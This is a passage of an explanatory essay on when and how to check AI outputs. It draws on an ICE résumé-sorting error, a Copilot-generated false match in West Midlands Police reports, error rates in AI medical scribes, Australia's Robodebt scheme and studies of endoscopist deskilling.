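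Former law enforcement officers could take a four-week online course. Everyone else was supposed to spend eight weeks at a training centre in Georgia, where they learned immigration law and firearms handling and took fitness tests, according to The Daily Beast. But the tool treated anyone whose résumé contained the word "officer" as a former law enforcement officer. Gizmodo reports that this included compliance officers, who make sure companies follow rules, and people who had written that they hoped to become ICE officers. As a result, some recruits with no police experience went to field offices after the shorter course.

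ICE had asked for a simple clerical task, sorting résumés into two groups. The people who assigned recruits to courses relied on the result, and so did the field offices that received the recruits. Almost anyone who read a résumé could have caught the mistake. The misclassified recruits knew they had never been police officers, but they may not have known that the short course was meant for people who had. One official said the agency eventually found out that "a bunch of the people who were LEOs weren't LEOs" (law enforcement officers). The two officials didn't know how many recruits the tool had misclassified.

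The AI error gave the recruits it missorted four weeks of online training instead of eight weeks in person, but it wasn't the only problem with training. ICE had recently cut its standard course from 20 weeks to eight, so even correctly sorted recruits got much less training than earlier ones. An October 2025 NBC report, which PolitiFact cites, said some recruits had started training without full vetting. The rush to hire also gave staff a reason to let software read the résumés.

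Unlike the false match, this error followed a pattern, so a small sample would probably have revealed it. Suppose 30% of the people on the short course had no police experience. Someone who read 20 randomly chosen résumés from that course would have had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding no mistakes (0.7²⁰). Sampling would have been much less useful in Birmingham, where the invented match was one item among everything the police had collected.

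### How the stakes stayed hidden

In Birmingham, the police reused an AI answer for a more serious purpose. The intelligence manager looked up background for a plan to accommodate the fans, and the silver commander later put the result in a report defending a decision to exclude them. The same thing happens if a colleague copies the figure from the office worker's slide into the board's paper on the factory. The person who knows how the figure was produced may never see that paper.

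This separates two kinds of knowledge needed for triage. Whoever asked the AI knows that the answer came from an AI and that nobody has checked it, while whoever uses the answer later knows what is at stake. In Birmingham, the separation was only partial, because the intelligence manager also briefed the gold meeting and so knew that commanders were hearing about the match. But the advisory group couldn't tell from the report that one sentence had come from Copilot.

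At ICE, the purpose stayed the same throughout, but sorting résumés was dangerous because one of the resulting groups got less training. The sorting looked like harmless clerical work, and the EU's AI Act exempts some "narrow procedural" sorting from its high-risk rules largely because it seems harmless. The people most at risk were those the recruits might later arrest, and they appeared nowhere in the files. Someone who considered only how the tool affected applicants would have seen little harm in a shorter course.

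The stakes can also depend on which error the AI makes. Suppose the worker asks an assistant to summarise meetings, and 5% of the summaries contain an error. Of these errors, 98% are minor, such as a misspelt name, and cost $10 each to fix. The other 2% leave out the word "not" and reverse a decision, which costs $20,000 each time. The average error then costs about $410. If a check costs $2 and catches half of all errors, it saves an average of $10.25 per summary and is well worth doing. But a worker who pictures a typical error will estimate the saving at 25 cents and skip the check.

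The worker could also check only the parts where a small slip would matter most, such as names, dates, amounts and negatives. That takes less time than rereading everything, but it won't catch an important point that the summary leaves out.

### Checking at the point of use

One remedy is to check an output when someone is about to rely on it for a decision, because the stakes are much easier to see by then. This can also save work, since police may look up hundreds of facts while planning an operation, and most of them never reach a report. If a report contains 60 factual claims and each takes ten minutes to trace, checking them all takes ten hours, which is very little for a match that cost about £2 million to police.

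Like the courts' rule on citations, a check at the point of use also covers claims from every source. It would have applied to the claim about 5,000 Dutch officers as well as to the false match. The Home Affairs Committee's chair took a similar view in a statement to the Commons, calling it "extraordinary" that nobody had cross-checked the information, "whether from AI or elsewhere" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

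But the claim may already have influenced people by the time someone checks it. If Cooke is right that the inaccuracies were in the commanders' minds, a correction to the written report on 23 October would have come too late for the original recommendation. A false claim can also seem better supported the longer it circulates. By October, the match had appeared in an email, a plan and a briefing, all based on the same search, so an officer who looked for confirmation in the force's own files could have found it three times. The check has to use an independent source, such as a fixture list or another police force.

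It also isn't obvious who should do the checking. MPs criticised the advisory group, the final user of the police report, for accepting its claims too easily, but also concluded that such groups aren't equipped to challenge the evidence they receive. The silver commander who wrote the report was better placed to check it, since he could call other forces and ask colleagues where each claim came from. But he had a recommendation to defend, so a colleague without one might have checked more carefully.

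### Labels that travel with the output

With a label such as "Copilot search, 5 September, not checked", later users would know what the person who ran the search knew. Writing it takes a few seconds and doesn't require predicting how the output will be used. The inspectorate's final report recommended something similar in September 2026. As described in Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), under new guidance, members of safety advisory groups should declare where they have used AI and treat AI-generated material as always needing human verification. The inspectorate also wants chief constables to put quality checks on intelligence reports and risk assessments prepared with AI.

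Labels are easy to lose, though. The intelligence manager passed the match on at a meeting as well as in writing, and people rarely repeat a caveat every time they mention a fact. Anyone who retypes a sentence into a new document can also omit its label. Readers should therefore treat an unlabelled claim as unchecked. Otherwise, a claim will look more reliable once it loses its label.

Staff who use AI without permission also have a reason not to label its outputs. The Home Affairs Committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody told Guildford about it at first. The force had a written policy on who could use Copilot and for what, according to minutes quoted by The Jewish Chronicle. Suspending the tool may worsen this problem if some staff keep using AI and stop mentioning it. Others may use AI without realising it, as the British prosecutor apparently did.

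Labelling a claim "AI" is less useful than recording who checked it and against what. Someone may have verified an AI answer thoroughly, while a senior officer's guess about Dutch police numbers would carry no AI label. If most of a document is marked as AI-generated, readers will probably start to ignore the marks, much as developers stop reading permission prompts.

The label works better if it blocks something. ICE could have recorded each applicant's category as "assigned by software, unconfirmed" and set its system to refuse a place on the short course until a person had confirmed the category. This is easier with a database than with a written report because software can read the field, so nobody has to remember the caveat. Someone could still click "confirm" without opening the résumé, so the system might ask them to enter the name of the police force where the applicant had worked.

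Kent Police has a simpler rule, which requires its staff to check the accuracy of any material that Copilot reviews or creates. If the intelligence manager in Birmingham had followed such a rule, a few minutes of checking on 5 September would have been enough, and nobody would have needed a label. But the rule takes as much time as any other uniform rule, and later users still can't tell whether anyone did the check.

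### Sorting again when the purpose changes

Organisations could also reassess the stakes whenever someone reuses an output for a new purpose, because that is when the first judgement is most likely to be out of date. Staff then wouldn't have to guess every possible future use.

The police in Birmingham had an unusually clear signal that the purpose had changed. After the ban drew public criticism, the advisory group's chair asked for a written report with information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The force had at most eight days to write it, and added far more material than it had given the group before. Some of that material skipped the usual validation. Knowing the stakes had risen wasn't enough, because the force didn't make sure anyone had both the job of rechecking old material and the time to do it.

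Most changes of purpose are harder to notice. Nobody announces that a figure from a slide has gone into a board paper, and recording everywhere an output goes would take more work than many of the checks. A practical compromise is to reassess an output at a few obvious points, such as when it leaves the organisation or enters a document that someone will use to make a decision. The false match would have been due for reassessment at the gold meeting on 17 September, a month before the ban.

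This remedy wouldn't have helped ICE, because the tool did what the agency had always intended it to do. Before using it, ICE needed to ask what would happen to someone placed in the wrong group. A former police officer sent to Georgia by mistake would lose a few weeks, but a compliance officer assigned to the online course by mistake could start work without any in-person firearms training.

Since only one of these mistakes was dangerous, ICE could have checked only the people the tool classed as experienced. Checking 1,000 résumés at two minutes each would have taken about 33 hours, less than one person's working week.

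## Errors whose harm came later

West Midlands Police took four months to find out that the false match came from Copilot. Other errors take much longer to cause harm. If an AI tool leaves a penicillin allergy out of a patient's record, the omission does no harm until a doctor prescribes penicillin. By then, whoever approved the record may have approved thousands more in the same way.

### Clinical notes drafted by AI

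An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note, which the doctor should correct before signing. England's health service uses 27 different scribes, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*.

Early concern was about invented text. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that about 1% of transcripts from OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper contained phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Newer studies examine the finished notes, which can also leave things out.

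In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes. AI models searched the 565 resulting notes for errors and then tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Many of these errors concerned allergies or medication. Two of the scribes recorded a physical examination in their notes of some telephone consultations. Two clinicians judged samples of the surviving errors and upheld 32 out of 33.

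The scribes had no access to patient records, and access would have prevented some invented names and dates. Without those errors, the figure falls to 24.8%. The figure also depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues told the reviewing model to be strict, it confirmed 9.3% of a sample of possible errors, compared with 79.0% when they told it to be lenient. A clinic therefore has to decide which errors matter before it can measure its scribe's error rate.

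In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), doctors at the University of California, Davis, assessed 356 AI drafts of notes from their own patient visits. Of these drafts, 18% left out something the doctor would have included, and 11.5% contained something invented. In 5.3%, an error, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes, could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. At that rate, about 400 of the 7,545 notes in the two-month pilot would have started with such an error. The true number could be higher, because doctors can't report a missing detail that they have forgotten themselves.

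Doctors typically changed 9% of the words in a draft and left 14.9% of drafts unchanged. They may still have reviewed the unchanged drafts, since they had no complaint about 68% of the drafts they assessed. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. The pilot didn't measure how many errors remained in the signed notes.

Doctors seem to focus their edits on content that affects treatment. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 edited passages from 200 notes. Tests and procedures came up in 40.0% of the passages and medication in 27.3%, while only 7.2% involved changes of style. These figures don't measure the errors doctors missed.

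### How a wrong note reaches a treatment

Around the time a London patient went to hospital with severe tonsillitis, an AI-generated summary in his medical record falsely stated that he had diabetes. Nolan (2025) reports in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* that the patient was later invited to a diabetic screening appointment. He assumed it was a clerical mistake. The next day, a nurse taking a routine blood sample asked about the diagnosis, and together they found the summary, according to an account reposted by Patient Safety Learning.

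Once the false diagnosis was in the record, the invitation went out without anyone making another mistake. This patient was lucky that he knew he wasn't diabetic and that the nurse asked. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, found that patients are often the ones who notice errors by AI scribes. In one of its cases, a summary left out a consultant's instruction for the patient to ask for more migraine medication. A patient who has forgotten such an instruction won't notice that it is missing.

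Omissions get harder to catch with time. A doctor who signs an AI-drafted note the same afternoon may remember an allergy it left out, but a doctor who reads the note two years later sees fluent text with nothing obviously wrong.

Some errors are hard to catch even on the day they are made. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes simulated visits in which interpreters made 20 errors. One scribe included 11 of them in its notes and another included 12. A doctor who checks such a note against what the interpreter said won't find these errors, because the two match.

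### False debts in Australia

Robodebt was an older automated system that didn't use machine learning. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used it to recover social security payments that it believed it had overpaid. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the system used income averaging, which meant dividing a yearly total from tax records by 26 and treating the result as the income for every fortnight.

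Suppose someone earns $1,300 a fortnight for 20 fortnights, then loses the job and receives a benefit of $550 a fortnight for the remaining six fortnights of the year. (All amounts are in Australian dollars.) They earn $26,000 over the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. For simplicity, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $150 a fortnight.

| Each fortnight without work | What happened | What averaging assumes |
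|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $550 | $125 |
| Benefit paid | $550 | $550 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $425 |

This person reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but averaging produces a debt of 6 × $425 = $2,550. The method works for people whose income is steady all year. People who claim unemployment benefits for part of a year are unlikely to have a steady income, so the government was using the method where it was especially unreliable.

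Before Robodebt, staff looked into mismatches with tax records and could ask employers for details. The new system removed most of that work. It told people about the mismatch and left them to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they didn't, the government could rely on their average income.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this use of averaging would be inconsistent with social security law. The commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". From 2017, while the scheme was running, members of an appeals tribunal rejected individual debts based on averaging, but the department didn't appeal, so no higher court ruled on the method. The government didn't stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, when it also conceded a court case about such a debt.

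### How modest debts became a large harm

The $2,550 debt would have been more than nine weeks of benefit for the person who received the notice, though an official who looked at the amount alone might have thought a mistake would be minor and easy to refund. Some debts were much larger. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that the government twice sought more than $14,000 from the woman who led the class action.

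When the Federal Court approved a first settlement in 2021, it put the invalid debts at about $1.76 billion. They were spread over some 433,000 people, an average of about $4,100 each. Refunds couldn't undo all the harm. SBS reports that some people went hungry and some died by suicide.

Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* describes two rounds of compensation. The government paid about $112 million in 2022, and on 23 June 2026 the court approved another $475 million. About 125,000 people registered for the second round, so they will get an average of $3,800 each. With legal and administrative costs, the second settlement totals $548.5 million, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). The compensation is in addition to refunded debts and interest. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4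 billion.

The first settlement was reached before the Royal Commission uncovered more about what had gone wrong. Although the scheme had already ended, the court and the victims' lawyers didn't yet have the full information.

Random mistakes by officers would have made some debts too high and others too low, but averaging repeated the same mistake across hundreds of thousands of cases. A check of the method would have covered every debt, so nobody needed to predict which ones would do the most harm. If getting payslips and recalculating benefits had cost $200 per person, testing 500 people would have cost $100,000, which is less than the total of 25 average debts.

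### Endoscopists working without AI

Relying on AI could also weaken a person's ability to check it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date of the colonoscopy determined whether the AI was on. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after it, all done without AI. The share in which endoscopists found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). All 19 endoscopists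 had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The study was observational, so something other than AI could explain the fall. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Endoscopists may have found less because they were busier. The centres could take more patients from their waiting lists because Poland's screening programme had paused. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything that had changed.

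The results from colonoscopies done with AI support this objection. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a lower rate than they had without AI a few months earlier. Loss of skill might explain the drop if the endoscopists had become less attentive in general, but so might a heavier workload or different patients. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed, though there were too few to rule out a difference.

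A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

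| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group's results differed significantly between the first and last periods. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped, and any loss may disappear once people stop using AI. However, the Norwegian trial was small, and some of the inexperienced endoscopists did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last period. The inexperienced endoscopists were also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss.

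A third study followed 53 endoscopists for three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), those who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving at colonoscopies done without AI, and the others' performance didn't change significantly. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study, which Budzyń and colleagues themselves call "hypothesis-generating". The Polish study is a good reason to measure skill, but weak evidence that using AI for a few months makes experts worse.

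If the effect is real, skipping a check during triage could also make later checks less effective. The Polish detection rate fell by about a fifth. With the same proportional drop, a reviewer who had caught 70% of errors would catch about 55%.

### Why people don't learn from delayed harm

Delay alone barely reduces the stakes. At 5% interest, a $10,000 loss in five years is equivalent to losing about $7,800 today. The main problem is that people have to decide whether to check many more outputs before they learn what happened to the first ones.

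Let n be the number of outputs someone accepts per year and D the delay in years before an error does harm. With error rate p and catch rate q, the number of errors already in use when the first harm appears is roughly

n × D × p × (1 − q).

Suppose a doctor signs 4,000 AI-drafted notes a year, 5.3% of the drafts contain a serious error, and the doctor corrects nine in ten of those errors. About 21 serious errors a year remain in the notes. If the harm takes two years to appear, about 42 wrong notes will be in patients' records before the doctor hears of any problem. The doctor may never hear of the harm if the patient has moved to another clinic.

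During those two years, the doctor's experience suggests that the scribe is safe, so the doctor may conclude that its notes are accurate or that mistakes in them don't matter. Either belief is a reason to check less. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people who had incentives and learned immediately whether each answer was right rejected wrong advice twice as often, but a doctor with a scribe gets no such feedback.

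Sometimes the feedback is misleading. People paid false Robodebts because they couldn't find old payslips or didn't know they could object. To the department, these payments looked the same as payments of real debts.

The person who saves time by not checking rarely suffers the harm from a missed error. A doctor who signs a note quickly gets home earlier, but the patient may be harmed later, under another doctor's care. Liability changes this somewhat. Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, warns that errors in AI notes are hard to detect and could lead to lawsuits. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that clinicians who did more complex reasoning and faced more scrutiny over billing and legal risk reported putting more effort into corrections. Doctors may have a stronger incentive to check when an error could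 get a bill rejected next month than when it could harm a patient in three years.

### Auditing later, and measuring something sooner

An organisation can check a random sample of outputs once the truth is likely to be known. A year after an AI drafted a patient's note, an auditor could ask the patient which drugs they take and what they are allergic to. A lawyer could compare a contract summary with what happened when the contract ended. The auditor shouldn't be the person who approved the output. The definition of an error also has to stay the same from one audit to the next, because the results from Fox and colleagues suggest that a change in strictness could look like a change in the AI.

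Some harms appear only after even a long audit has ended. In *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate* (GI & Hepatology News), Nanette van Roermund describes ten years of follow-up suggesting that cancers found more than four years after a colonoscopy may still come from missed polyps. A hospital that counted cancers for only four years would miss those cases.

Endoscopists deal with this by also measuring adenoma detection rates, which are available sooner. Higher rates go with fewer later cancers, so hospitals can judge an endoscopist's work without waiting a decade. The Polish researchers used this measure to detect a change within three months. Other fields would need an early measure that predicts later harm equally well, which takes years of research to establish.

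Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the share of AI-drafted notes that doctors leave unedited. This is quick and cheap. A sudden rise could mean that doctors have stopped reading carefully, but it could also mean that the AI scribe has improved, so a clinic would still need to examine some of the notes. Sending patients their notes within a day or two might be more useful, because patients could correct a wrong drug before anyone prescribes it.

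### Limiting how much can go wrong before anyone knows

If a company can't shorten the delay, it can accept fewer outputs until the first results arrive. In the doctor's case, using the scribe for 400 notes a year instead of 4,000 would leave about four serious errors after two years instead of 42. The Australian government could have sent notices to 500 people and sent no more until independent reviewers had examined every case, including those of people who didn't reply.

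Nolla Health's acne pilot uses limits of this kind in its early stages. They work best if each stage lasts longer than the harm takes to appear. Side effects of a skin treatment may appear within weeks, but few companies will hold back a product for ten years to count cancer cases. No one seems to have directly tested how much such limits reduce delayed harm from AI.

A clinic could also limit which content a scribe writes, letting it draft the description of symptoms but having the doctor enter allergies and doses by hand. Some clinicians already use scribes only for the parts of a note they consider reliable. This gives up some of the time the scribe saves, and the doctor can still make mistakes, but the scribe no longer writes some of the details most likely to cause harm later if they are wrong.

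### Practising without AI

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, either in routine work or in simulations. They also want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. They argue that a doctor who practises one skill less may be using the time for something more valuable, such as examining parts of the bowel that are hard to see. On this view, hospitals don't need to preserve every old skill, only those that doctors need when the AI fails.

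Separate audits are useful because a hospital that measures only performance with AI can't tell whether its doctors could manage without it. The case for scheduling practice without AI is less certain. The Polish endoscopists still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, far more practice than most employers would schedule, and their detection rate fell anyway. If AI caused the fall, that much practice wasn't enough to prevent it, and if something else did, the study gives no reason to schedule the practice.

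Practice might work better with feedback. An endoscopist who misses an adenoma on an AI-free day usually doesn't find out, and so may learn very little from the day. In a simulation with recorded colonoscopies, an instructor can immediately show the endoscopist what they missed, and no patient loses the benefit of the AI. The office worker could similarly read a few contracts without the assistant each month and then compare their reading with a lawyer's.
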